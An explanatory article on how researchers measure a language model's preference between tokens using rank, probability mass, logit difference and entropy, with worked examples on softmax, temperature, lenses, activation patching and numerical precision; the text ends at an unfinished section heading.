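# Probability mass and rank as measures of a language model's preference between tokens

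## How a model's scores become ranks and probabilities

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each token (a piece of text from a fixed list) is to come next. To produce a chatbot's reply, software repeatedly picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers can use the model's scores and probabilities, rather than the finished reply, to measure whether it prefers one token to another, such as "Yes" to "No" after a question. They use several measures, including rank, which is a token's position when all tokens are sorted from most to least likely. Probability mass is the share of the total probability that a token holds. The logit difference is the gap between two tokens' raw scores, from which the probabilities are calculated. All three measures come from the same calculation, but a preference can look strong on one and slight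 on another.

### From text to logits

The pieces, called tokens, may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, a small model that researchers often study, has 50,257 entries. Each model splits text in its own way. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Spaces and capitals also matter, so "No", " No" and "no" are usually separate tokens. The model scores each one separately, even though they are surface forms of the same answer.

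Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list that can contain thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward network, which works on one position at a time. Each attention head and feedforward network adds its output to a running sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture this way and calls the running sum the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the final internal state, which is the sum at the last position after the last layer.

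The unembedding matrix converts this final state into scores. It has one column for every token in the vocabulary, each as long as the state. Multiplying the state by a token's column, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives that token's score, called its logit, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. GPT-2 produces 50,257 logits each time it predicts a token.

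### The softmax and what cancels in it

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Write z_A for the logit of token A and p_A for its probability. Then

p_A = exp(z_A) / S, where S = exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V)

and V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by S makes the probabilities add up to 1. A higher logit always yields a higher probability, so sorting by either gives the same order. But S contains every token's logit, which means that A's probability can fall while A's own logit stays exactly where it was.

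Adding 1 to every logit changes nothing in the output, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out, because the numerator and S grow by the same factor. A single logit of 2.2 therefore says nothing by itself. The distance between two logits does carry information, and two lines of algebra give its meaning:

p_A / p_B = (exp(z_A) / S) / (exp(z_B) / S) = exp(z_A − z_B)

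ln(p_A / p_B) = z_A − z_B

The sum S cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, so the logit difference between A and B equals the logarithm of that ratio, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

Suppose that A has a logit of 2.20 and B has a logit of 2.00. Their exponentials are 9.03 and 7.39. If the exponentials of all other tokens add up to 65.7, then the total, S, is about 82.1, and the probabilities are about 0.11 for A and 0.09 for B. If the other logits fall until their exponentials add up to almost nothing, S shrinks to about 16.4, and the probabilities rise to about 0.55 and 0.45. A is ahead of B by 0.20 logits in both cases, but its lead in probability grows from 2 to 10 percentage points.

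### The measures

A token's full-vocabulary rank is its place among all tokens sorted by score, with rank 1 at the top. Some authors, including Heimersheim and Nanda, count from 0. A token's candidate rank is its place among only the candidate tokens, the two or more being compared. A token can rank very high among the candidates but low in the full vocabulary. In an invented example from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question scores highest among the four letters offered, but the top token in the whole vocabulary is "Zygote". Candidate rank is nonetheless a common way to score such tests. *My Answer is C*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, describes how evaluators rank the answers by the log probability of the first token and take the top one as the model's choice.

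Probability mass is the share of the distribution on one token or a set of tokens. For example, the mass on "No", " No" and "no" is the sum of their probabilities. The probability gap is the probability of one candidate minus that of the other in one run of the model. It is easy to confuse with the probability change, which is a single token's probability after an intervention, or at a later layer, minus its probability before. If an intervention raises A from 0.11 to 0.20 and B from 0.09 to 0.18, the probability change is 9 percentage points for each token, but the gap between them stays at 2 points.

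The logit difference is on a logarithmic scale. A difference of 0 means that A and B are equally probable, 0.69 means that A is twice as probable as B, and 2.30 means that A is ten times as probable.

Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p summed over the vocabulary, describes the whole distribution rather than a pair of tokens. It is zero when one token holds all the mass and largest when every token has an equal share. For the pair at 0.11 and 0.09, the entropy of the full distribution depends on how the other 0.80 is divided. The table shows two contrasting cases, one with 80 other tokens at 0.01 each and one with a single token C at 0.80.

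| | A 0.55, B 0.45 | A 0.11, B 0.09, 80 others at 0.01 | A 0.11, B 0.09, C at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vocabulary rank of A and B | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Candidate rank of A and B | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Probability gap | 10 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Logit difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 4.14 | 0.64 |

The outer columns have similar entropies, although A and B together have all of the probability in one and a fifth of it in the other. Entropy measures how concentrated a distribution is, regardless of which tokens it is concentrated on.

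### Choosing a token

Generating text requires a rule for picking a token from the distribution. The simplest is greedy decoding, which Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, define as always taking the most probable token. Its output depends only on full-vocabulary rank. If A has probability 0.55 and B has 0.45, greedy decoding outputs A every time the prompt is run, and it would do the same at 0.501 and 0.499. If A has 0.11 and B has 0.09, the output depends on how the remaining 0.80 is distributed. If that 0.80 is split among tokens with 0.01 each, greedy decoding again outputs A every time. If it all belongs to a third token, C, greedy decoding never outputs A or B.

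Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If token A has probability 0.55 and token B has 0.45, 1,000 draws produce A about 550 times and B about 450 times. If the probabilities are 0.11 and 0.09, the counts are about 110 and 90, and the other 800 or so draws produce other tokens. Among the draws that produce A or B, A's share is about 55 per cent in both cases, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

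Most systems that sample also have a temperature setting, T, and divide every logit by T before applying the softmax, the form that *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) gives as standard. Changing T changes the logit differences and the probabilities but not the order of the tokens, as long as T is positive. At T = 0.5 every logit difference doubles, so A's lead over B becomes 0.40. The pair at 0.55 and 0.45 changes to 0.60 and 0.40. The pair at 0.11 and 0.09 becomes 0.43 and 0.29 if the rest of the mass was on 80 low-probability tokens, but both fall below 0.02 if it was on C. A report therefore needs to give the temperature with a probability, but not with a rank.

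### Reading and replacing internal states

The unembedding step normally runs after the last layer, but the states at all layers have the same length, so a researcher can multiply an earlier state by the same matrix. A method that gets vocabulary scores from an intermediate state in this way is called a lens. The simplest version, the logit lens, takes the state after some layer, applies the model's final normalisation (a rescaling step), multiplies by the unembedding matrix and applies the softmax. The result is a full next-token distribution, roughly the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers, and every measure in the table applies to it. Lincroft and colleagues describe the usual display as a grid of layers and text positions, where each cell shows the top token and one number, which can be a probability, rank or entropy. However, training does not fit the intermediate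 states to the final matrix, and *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that readings from early layers can be poorly calibrated. The tuned lens is meant to fix this with a small learned correction at each layer, which, as *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) explains, is trained to bring that layer's distribution as close as possible to the final one. The Jacobian lens, used in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), replaces the correction with an averaged linear map from the intermediate state to the final one. A lens shows what can be decoded from a state, but an intervention is needed to determine whether later layers use that information.

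Activation patching is such an intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with two prompts and three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris", and the researcher saves its internal activations. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome". In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run and lets the rest of the model compute from there. If "Paris" does better than it did in the corrupted run, the component carries some of the information that separates the two prompts. Repeating this for every component shows where that information is. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that copying from the clean run into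 the corrupted one tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation.

The effect of patching can be measured by probability, logit difference or rank. Zhang and Nanda define one patching effect as the probability of "Paris" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. For the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", they do the same subtraction and divide the result by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 after patching. The normalised effect is then 1.5 / 6, or 0.25. If "Paris" and "Rome" together hold nearly all the probability, the probability of "Paris" has risen from about 0.05 to 0.18. The candidates' ranks have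 not changed, since "Rome" is still first. Studies that count rank changes over many test items report a flip rate, the share of items on which the intervention changes the top-ranked candidate, and this item would count as a zero.

### Four meanings of "the model prefers A to B"

When "prefers" describes next-token scores, it refers to one of at least four measurable facts and assumes nothing about whether a model wants anything. A sentence in a paper's abstract often doesn't make clear which fact was measured.

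- A is the single most likely output. This is a claim about full-vocabulary rank, and it predicts what greedy decoding will produce. It holds at 0.55 and 0.45, and it fails at 0.11 and 0.09 when C has 0.80.
- The model produces A more often than B. This is a claim about sampling. For a single prompt it requires only that A be more probable than B, so it is true in every column of the table, including the one where both are rare.
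- The model gives A a wide margin over B. Here one has to say which margin. A threshold of 5 percentage points would separate the pair at 0.55 and 0.45 from the pair at 0.11 and 0.09; no threshold on the logit difference could.
- Some component inside the model pushes towards A. Since the final state is a sum of component outputs, and each logit is that state multiplied by a column, every component has its own direct contribution to the logit difference. Ferrando and colleagues compute it by multiplying the component's output by A's column and by B's column and subtracting the second product from the first. A positive result suggests that the component promotes A over B.

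One part of a network can push towards A while the model produces almost any output. In the worked example, A's lead of 0.20 could be the sum of +1.50 from one attention head and −1.30 from everything else in the network. If that head's direct contribution were removed and the rest stayed the same, B would lead by 1.30.

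## How a token can rank first with a small or reversed probability gap

Within a single next-token distribution, the higher-ranked of two tokens always has the higher probability, because rank and probability both follow the order of the logits. The gap can be small, since a token can rank first by any margin above zero. A reversed gap, where A ranks above B but B has more probability, appears only when researchers add up the probabilities of several tokens, multiply probabilities along a longer answer, average over prompts or compare two runs of the model.

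### How little a leading token can hold

The size of a gap depends on two quantities. Write d for the logit difference between A and B, and m for the probability mass that the two hold together. Since p_A / p_B = exp(d), a little algebra gives

p_A − p_B = m × (exp(d) − 1) / (exp(d) + 1)

At d = 0.20, the gap is about 0.10 of m. The pair at 0.55 and 0.45 had five times the gap of the pair at 0.11 and 0.09 because its m is five times as large. The gap can never exceed m, however large d becomes.

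When the distribution is flat, the top token's probability and its lead over the second token are both small. Suppose a prompt asks for a first name, and the model gives " Maria" 0.04 and " Anna" 0.038, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. " Maria" ranks first with a lead of 0.2 percentage points. Greedy decoding outputs it every time, while sampling produces it in about 4 draws out of 100. In general, a token at rank k has a probability of at most 1/k, because k tokens, including itself, have at least that probability. Rank guarantees a minimum above zero only for the first token, which must have at least 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, or about 0.002 per cent for GPT-2.

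A token can also rank high with almost no probability when the distribution is sharply peaked. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, allowing only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one item, Qwen3-4B began to answer the quoted question instead, giving the letter "A" a probability that rounds to 1.0. The digit "5", which begins "50", ranked fifth in the vocabulary with a probability of about 5 in a trillion.

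Evaluators often keep only the candidates and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines a model's confidence in an answer letter in two ways, as the raw first-token probability and as that letter's share of the probability on the valid letters. Rescaling sets m to 1 and leaves d unchanged. Two candidates at 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 50. In the Qwen3-4B example, the first tokens of the five permitted numbers had a total probability of 5.36 trillionths, of which "5", the first token of "50", had 5.27. After rescaling, "50" would score about 98 per cent. Its candidate rank is 1 with or without rescaling, so neither the rank nor the rescaled score shows that the model was about to write something else.

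Guo and colleagues check whether the probabilities of the options' first tokens add up to at least one half, and whether the top token in the vocabulary is one of the options. The two checks disagreed on only 13 of 1,024 readings in their main comparison, but the disagreements were concentrated in particular models. When the researchers supplied the opening words of falcon-7b-instruct's reply, the top token was an option on all 64 items, but its probability was only 0.122 to 0.315, and roughly 47 per cent of the probability lay outside the five options. With a different prompt, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct ranked an option first on 56 of 64 items, although the options' total probability never reached one half. The checks can also disagree in the other direction. If five options have a probability of 0.11 each, they total 0.55, but a single outside token at 0.20 ranks first.

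### Several spellings of one answer

Adding tokens together can reverse a gap as well as shrink it. Suppose that after a yes-or-no question the model gives these probabilities, with the remaining 0.24 scattered over many unrelated tokens:

- " Yes" 0.30 and " yes" 0.03, which add up to 0.33
- " No" 0.25, "No" 0.10 and " no" 0.08, which add up to 0.43

The token " Yes" ranks first, 5 percentage points ahead of " No", but the combined probability of all forms of "no" is 10 points higher than that of all forms of "yes". Greedy decoding therefore always outputs " Yes", while sampling at temperature 1 produces some form of "no" more often than "yes". Research on surface forms starts from cases like this.

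Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes which answer has more total probability, but not the order of the five tokens. It doubles every logit, which is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling. The squares for the "yes" forms are 0.0900 and 0.0009, which sum to 0.0909. Those for the "no" forms are 0.0625, 0.0100 and 0.0064, which sum to 0.0789, so the "yes" forms are now ahead. The table gives each answer's share of the probability mass on these five tokens.

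| Temperature | "Yes" forms | "No" forms | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 46% | " Yes" |
| 1 | 43% | 57% | " Yes" |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | " Yes" |

The two answers have equal probability mass at a temperature of about 0.61. Lowering the temperature concentrates each answer's mass on its most probable spelling, so the answer with the single most probable spelling eventually has more mass. Raising it makes the token probabilities more even, which favours the answer with more spellings. A claim about the mass on an answer therefore depends on the temperature and on the list of spellings. If a researcher left out the form of "No" that has no leading space, the remaining "no" forms would hold 0.33 and the two answers would tie at temperature 1.

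### Answers longer than one token

Many answers take several tokens, and then the first token's probability belongs to every continuation that starts with it. The probability of a full answer is a product of conditional probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

P(a_1 a_2 … a_n) = P(a_1) × P(a_2 | a_1) × … × P(a_n | a_1 … a_(n−1))

*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to the labels SUPPORTS and REFUTES. Llama-family models split SUPPORTS into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and REFUTES into "REF" and "UTES". In rare cases, the most likely first token belonged to one label and the most likely full label was the other. As a hypothetical example, suppose "S" has probability 0.45 and "REF" has 0.40. Because "S" can also begin other words, "UPPORT" follows it with probability only 0.80, and the final "S" is then certain.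 "UTES" follows "REF" with probability 0.98. The full-label probabilities are 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36 for SUPPORTS and 0.40 × 0.98 = 0.392 for REFUTES, so REFUTES leads by 3.2 percentage points even though the first token of SUPPORTS led by 5.

Correcting for length can reverse the result again. *Inside-Out* (2025), which measures factual knowledge in language models, computes both the plain product and its nth root, where n is the number of tokens. The root keeps long answers from scoring low just because their products have more factors below 1. For the two labels, it gives 0.36^(1/3) = 0.71 and 0.392^(1/2) = 0.63, so SUPPORTS ranks first again. These values are averages per token, so they don't have to add up to 1 over all answers, and the difference between them is not a probability gap.

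Different answers can also start with the same token, so that token can't distinguish them. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked models to rate health claims on a seven-point scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", and read the probabilities for the first token of the rating. Both ends of the scale start with the token "Strongly". Suppose the probabilities are 0.48 for "Strongly", 0.30 for "Agree", 0.12 for "Disagree", 0.06 for "Somewhat" and 0.04 for "Neutral". "Strongly" ranks first by 18 percentage points, but its lead doesn't show whether the model leans towards agreement or disagreement.

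Qi and Lerman resolve the tie by multiplying the probability of "Strongly" by the conditional probability of "Agree" or "Disagree" as the next token. If those conditional probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, then "Strongly Agree" has 0.48 × 0.45 = 0.216 and "Strongly Disagree" has 0.48 × 0.55 = 0.264. "Agree", at 0.30, is then the most probable complete rating, assuming that the answer always ends there. The conditional probabilities must be computed with "Strongly" already in the text, because the model's next-token distribution depends on the preceding tokens. Qi and Lerman then rescale the probabilities of the seven ratings to add up to 1.

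In their description, the other five ratings have distinct first tokens, but "Somewhat Agree" and "Somewhat Disagree" also begin with the same word, so they appear to need the same treatment. Counting one token for two ratings would affect the entropy as well as the ranking. Two ratings at 0.5 each and five at zero have a normalised entropy of 1 / log2(7), or 0.356. Qi and Lerman report a lower bound of about 0.35 in their entropy data and attribute it to probability left over on the other stance tokens. A double-counted first token would produce nearly the same figure, but the match alone doesn't show that it is the cause.

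Numbers raise the same problem when a model writes them digit by digit. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) computes the probability of "23" as that of "2" times that of "3" given "2", and counts "2" as a complete answer only if the text ends there. Otherwise the probability of "2" would include that of "20" and every other number in the twenties. Suppose "2" has probability 0.50 as a first digit and "7" has 0.35. After "2", the model ends the answer with probability 0.10 or continues with "0" (0.40), "3" (0.30) or "5" (0.20). The answer 2 then gets 0.05, 20 gets 0.20, 23 gets 0.15 and 25 gets 0.10. If the model stops after "7" with probability 0.95, the answer 7 gets 0.33, more than any of these, even though "7" ranks second as a first digit.

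Options can share a first token even when the mass on them is high. In G-Eval, a model rates texts on a numerical scale, and the prompt ends without a space before the rating. When Guo and colleagues added a space before each of the five options, the mass on the options' first tokens in Qwen3-4B rose from 0.0000126 to 0.994. But all five options now began with the same token, the space itself. In each of the seven models they tested, every first-token score was therefore identical, which left the correlation with human ratings undefined. Because options can share a token, the researchers count each shared token only once when they add up the mass. Counting it once per option would have given a total of nearly 5.

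Whether options share a token also depends on the text before them. Guo and colleagues found that some models attach the same word-boundary marker to every option when the software tokenizes each option on its own. Tokenizing each option as a continuation of the prompt fixes that error, but on Phi-3 the five numbers still shared a first token. Their first tokens differed only when the researchers supplied the start of the reply, so that the prompt ended in a space rather than a line break.

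### Averages over prompts

Most studies report a preference over many prompts, and the result can depend on what they average. Suppose token A has probability 0.31 and token B has 0.29 on four prompts, while on a fifth A has 0.15 and B has 0.75. A beats B on 80 per cent of the prompts, but the mean gap, A minus B, is (4 × 0.02 − 0.60) / 5 = −0.104. The win rate ignores the size of each gap, whereas the mean includes it, so the fifth prompt outweighs the other four together. Sampling equally often from all five prompts would therefore produce B more often than A, but greedy decoding would produce A on four of them, provided no third token is more probable.

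The sign of the mean gap can depend on temperature. As T approaches zero, the leading token's probability on each prompt approaches 1. The four narrow wins become gaps of nearly +1 and the heavy loss becomes a gap of nearly −1, so the mean approaches (4 − 1) / 5 = +0.60. If the other tokens' probabilities are negligible, the mean turns positive when T falls below about 0.13. The mean logit difference keeps the same sign at every temperature, because temperature divides every prompt's logit difference by the same T.

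However, the mean logit difference can disagree with the mean gap even at a fixed temperature. Take two prompts:

| | p_A | p_B | Probability gap | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | +0.0009 | +2.30 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.69 |
| Mean | 0.1505 | 0.30005 | −0.15 | +0.80 |

A leads by 0.80 on the mean logit difference but trails by 15 percentage points on the mean gap. Each token ranks above the other on one prompt, so the win rate is tied. The two means conflict because the tokens have a combined probability of only 0.0011 on prompt 1, which limits the gap there to about a tenth of a percentage point. The logit difference has no such limit, so a tenfold ratio counts the same whether the tokens are common or very rare. Over these prompts, the model will produce B twice as often as A. The tenfold ratio on prompt 1 should count in full when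 measuring how strongly a typical prompt favours A over B, but the model would almost never produce either token on that prompt.

Averaging ranks also has a weakness, since a single prompt on which a token ranks very low can dominate its average. If token A ranks first on four prompts and 900th on a fifth, its mean rank is 180.8, while token B, which ranks second on all five, has a mean rank of 2.

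The median option mass can be high even when the mass is very low on some prompts. Guo and colleagues supplied the start of the reply and measured a median option mass of 0.99 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the mass was below 0.5 on 7 of the 64 items, with a minimum of 0.002. On those seven items, most of the probability was on tokens outside the options, so the order of the options is weak evidence of what the model would write.

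### A rise that leaves the order unchanged

An intervention can raise one token's probability and lower another's without changing which ranks higher. Suppose a patch lowers A's probability from 0.60 to 0.50 and raises B's from 0.10 to 0.25. The logit difference between them falls from 1.79 to 0.69, and a researcher could fairly report that the patch shifts probability from A to B. But A still ranks first and is twice as probable as B.

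A's drop in probability doesn't show that the patch lowered A's logit. The remaining tokens' total probability fell from 0.30 to 0.25, so A and the rest both shrank by a sixth. The same would happen if the patch raised B's logit by 1.10 and left all other logits alone. That would triple exp(z_B) and increase the sum S by a fifth, which would reduce every other token's probability by a sixth.

The same care applies when using a lens to compare layers rather than runs. If B's probability rises from 0.10 at one layer to 0.25 at the next, the later layer has moved the prediction towards B. But B is the top prediction at that layer only if every other token has a probability below 0.25.

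### The same push from different starting points

Adding a fixed amount to a token's logit has very different effects on its probability, depending on where the token starts. If an intervention adds 2 to one logit and leaves the others unchanged, a probability of p becomes

p′ = p × exp(2) / (1 − p + p × exp(2))

where exp(2) is about 7.39.

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
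|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.015 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 23 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 46 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability most when that probability starts at about 0.27, and less as the starting point nears 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that in patching experiments, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Comparing two components by probability change can therefore rank them by the token's starting probability rather than by how much each changed its logit. The logit difference avoids this problem because adding 2 to A's logit always adds 2 to its difference from B's.

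The order in which a researcher applies two interventions matters for the same reason. Suppose each adds 2 to the logit of a token whose probability starts at 0.002. The first raises the probability by 1.3 percentage points, to 0.015, and the second raises it by another 8.4 points, to 0.099. Whichever intervention is applied second gets the higher score, even though both add the same amount to the logit.

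Whether increasing a token's logit changes its rank also depends on its starting probability. To outrank another token, it must gain more than the difference between their logits. If the token starts at a probability of 0.30 and the other is at 0.60, the difference is ln 2 = 0.69, so adding 2 to its logit is more than enough. If it starts at 0.002, the difference is ln 300 = 5.70, and the same increase is too small. In a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, Heimersheim and Nanda found that the correct answer's rank jumped around layer 15, where its logit passed those of the last competing tokens, and was insensitive to the other changes. Its probability jumped around layer 17, after only a modest increase in the logit difference.

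### What rescaling preserves

Changing the temperature keeps the order of tokens. Suppose the logits of tokens A and B satisfy z_A > z_B, and let the temperature T be any positive number. Then z_A / T > z_B / T, and because the exponential is increasing, exp(z_A / T) > exp(z_B / T). The softmax divides both by the same sum, so p_A > p_B. The same proof applies to multiplying every logit by a positive number.

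The proof covers single tokens at one position. It doesn't extend to sets of tokens, as the "yes" and "no" forms showed, because changing the temperature T can reorder the sets' total probabilities without reordering the individual tokens. It also doesn't extend to answers of several tokens, because the software applies the temperature separately at each step. In the seven-point example, "Agree" was the most probable complete rating at T = 1, with 0.30 against 0.264 for "Strongly Disagree". At T = 0.5, "Strongly" rises to 0.68 and "Disagree" after it rises to 0.60, so "Strongly Disagree" has 0.41, while "Agree" falls to 0.26. The most probable complete rating has changed, although every token has kept its rank at its own step. Qi and Lerman sampled their models' ratings at T = 0.5.

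Mixing the logits of two models can change even the order of single tokens, whereas resampling and changing the temperature can make a lower-ranked token more frequent but can't make it rank first. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, where they look for ways to rescue a model's failed attempts at reasoning problems. They average the model's logits with those of the earlier checkpoint from which it was trained, using weights of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. Suppose token A leads token B by 1 logit in the trained model and trails it by 4 in the earlier one. The mixed logit difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so B now ranks above A. With these gaps, A would keep its lead only if the trained model's weight were above 0.8.

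### Near-ties and numerical precision

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Many systems store each number in 16 bits, using the BF16 or FP16 format, and rounding errors can determine which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities ranks first. These errors depend on the order of additions, which can vary with the number of processors and with how many prompts the system handles at once.

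*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two greedy runs on the same question that choose different tokens. In one, "know" has a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" has 43.91. In the other, "have" has 46.65 per cent and "know" has 46.64. The logit difference between the two tokens changes by about 0.125, the smallest step that BF16 can represent for numbers between 16 and 32. Rounding can therefore create or remove a lead of almost 6 percentage points in a single run.

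*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for rounding to change which token ranks first. If rounding changes the leader's logit z_A by e_A and a rival's logit z_B by e_B, the rival overtakes when e_B − e_A > z_A − z_B, so an error common to both logits cancels. The researchers ran TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 mathematics problems in BF16 and in FP16, and 59 of the outputs differed. In 30 of those 59, the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16 at the point examined. The median margin was about 0.00001 logits where the outputs differed and 5.9 in matched cases where they agreed. The accumulated error inside the model was about the same size in both groups.

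Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 didn't reduce the disagreement, as expected from the proof, because a shared factor can't undo a reversal that rounding has already caused. Recomputing the last matrix multiplication in 32-bit precision when the top two candidates were within 0.001 of each other raised exact agreement from 41 to 63 per cent. Correcting only those two candidates worked as well as correcting the whole vocabulary.

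Averages can also hide these flips. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 27 of 100 problems correctly in one format and 28 in the other. Yet nine problems were correct only in the first format and ten only in the second, so 19 answers changed between right and wrong.

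## The case for rank

Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the top-ranked token, so predicting the output requires only the order of the tokens. Order is even more useful at intermediate layers, where scores come from a lens that can sort tokens sensibly while making the distribution much too flat or too peaked. Using only the order removes that error. However, a rank does not show how far apart the tokens' scores are, and its meaning depends on which tokens are in the list.

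### A first choice with a low probability

As the " Maria" example showed, the top-ranked token can have a low probability. A token at 0.01 ranks first if every other token has less, and a token at 0.30 ranks second if another has 0.60. A token's probability alone therefore doesn't show whether greedy decoding will output it.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) use rank because they consider it "a more direct proxy" than probability for what a decoding algorithm is likely to generate. They try to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer to a factual question is correct. At each layer, they apply the logit lens or the tuned lens and record the rank of the token that the model outputs. They also record the entropy, the token's negative log probability, and whether the token belongs to the smallest set of top tokens that holds a given share of the probability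 mass. A classifier combines these features.

With logit-lens features, the classifier separated right from wrong answers fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on open trivia questions across six models, and between 0.71 and 0.94 on multiple-choice questions. These scores don't isolate the contribution of rank. On the trivia questions, the most important features in every model were the final layer's entropy and the output token's negative log probability there. That counts against rank as a measure of confidence, but it is also expected under greedy decoding, because the output token then always ranks first in the final layer, whether the answer is right or wrong, and its rank there can't help the classifier. Its rank can vary only at earlier layers, and classifiers using only those layers did better than classifiers using only the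 final one.

### How the Jacobian lens produces a ranking

The most extensive use of rank inside a network is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words, either now or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has five steps.

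1. Take one prompt, one layer ℓ and one position t. Compute how a very small change to the internal state there would change the final state at t and at every later position t′. These derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. This gives one matrix per layer, J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t] with t′ ≥ t, and it stays the same for every later reading.
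3. To read a particular state h, multiply it by J. The result approximates the state's average effect on final states.
4. As in the logit lens, apply the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix and the softmax.
5. Sort the tokens by score and look at the top of the list.

The averaging in step 2 matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word when a concept is active with the particular use of that concept in the prompt. Averaging keeps mainly the general tendency. If J is replaced with the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, the method becomes the logit lens.

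The tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps because its training rewards matching the final prediction. On one question that requires the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network.

The scores from the Jacobian lens add up to 1, but they are poor estimates of what comes next. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses with the model's own next-token distribution, and the Jacobian lens matched it worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect", because they want intermediate concepts rather than an early view of the output. The mismatch is also a reason to read ranks instead of scores. A score of 0.03 for "spider" is not the probability that "spider" comes next,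 because the lens averages effects over many contexts and later positions. The rank of "spider" is easier to interpret, since it means that, on average across contexts, the state promotes "spider" more than the tokens below it.

### Why the order depends only on an inner product

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, derive exactly what this ranking depends on. Write u_w for the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token w. In the models they consider, the final normalisation turns a vector z into Γz / r(z), where Γ is a diagonal matrix of learned weights and r(z) is the root mean square of the entries of z, a positive number. The lens therefore gives token w the logit

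u_w · (Γ J h) / r(J h) = (d_w · h) / r(J h), where d_w = Jᵀ Γᵀ u_w

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The divisor r(J h) is the same for every token, so, like a temperature, it doesn't change their order. Token A therefore ranks above token B exactly when d_A · h is greater than d_B · h. At each layer, a token's direction d_w is the same for every prompt.

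The divisor does affect the probabilities. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with inner products of 6, 4 and 2.

| Shared divisor | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

As the divisor grows from 1 to 4, A's lead over B shrinks from 75 percentage points to 20, while the ranks stay the same. The divisor can differ between layers, so a fall in A's probability from one layer to the next may reflect a larger divisor rather than any loss of support for A relative to B. Comparing ranks avoids this problem, which also arises between models because their logits differ in typical size.

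But rank also discards how far one token's score is above another's. When Gurnee and colleagues check whether a concept is present above some threshold, they use the score for the concept's token, or the cosine similarity between the state and the token's direction, instead of ranking the vocabulary. Rank is therefore one of several measures they use.

### Ranks as evidence of an unspoken concept

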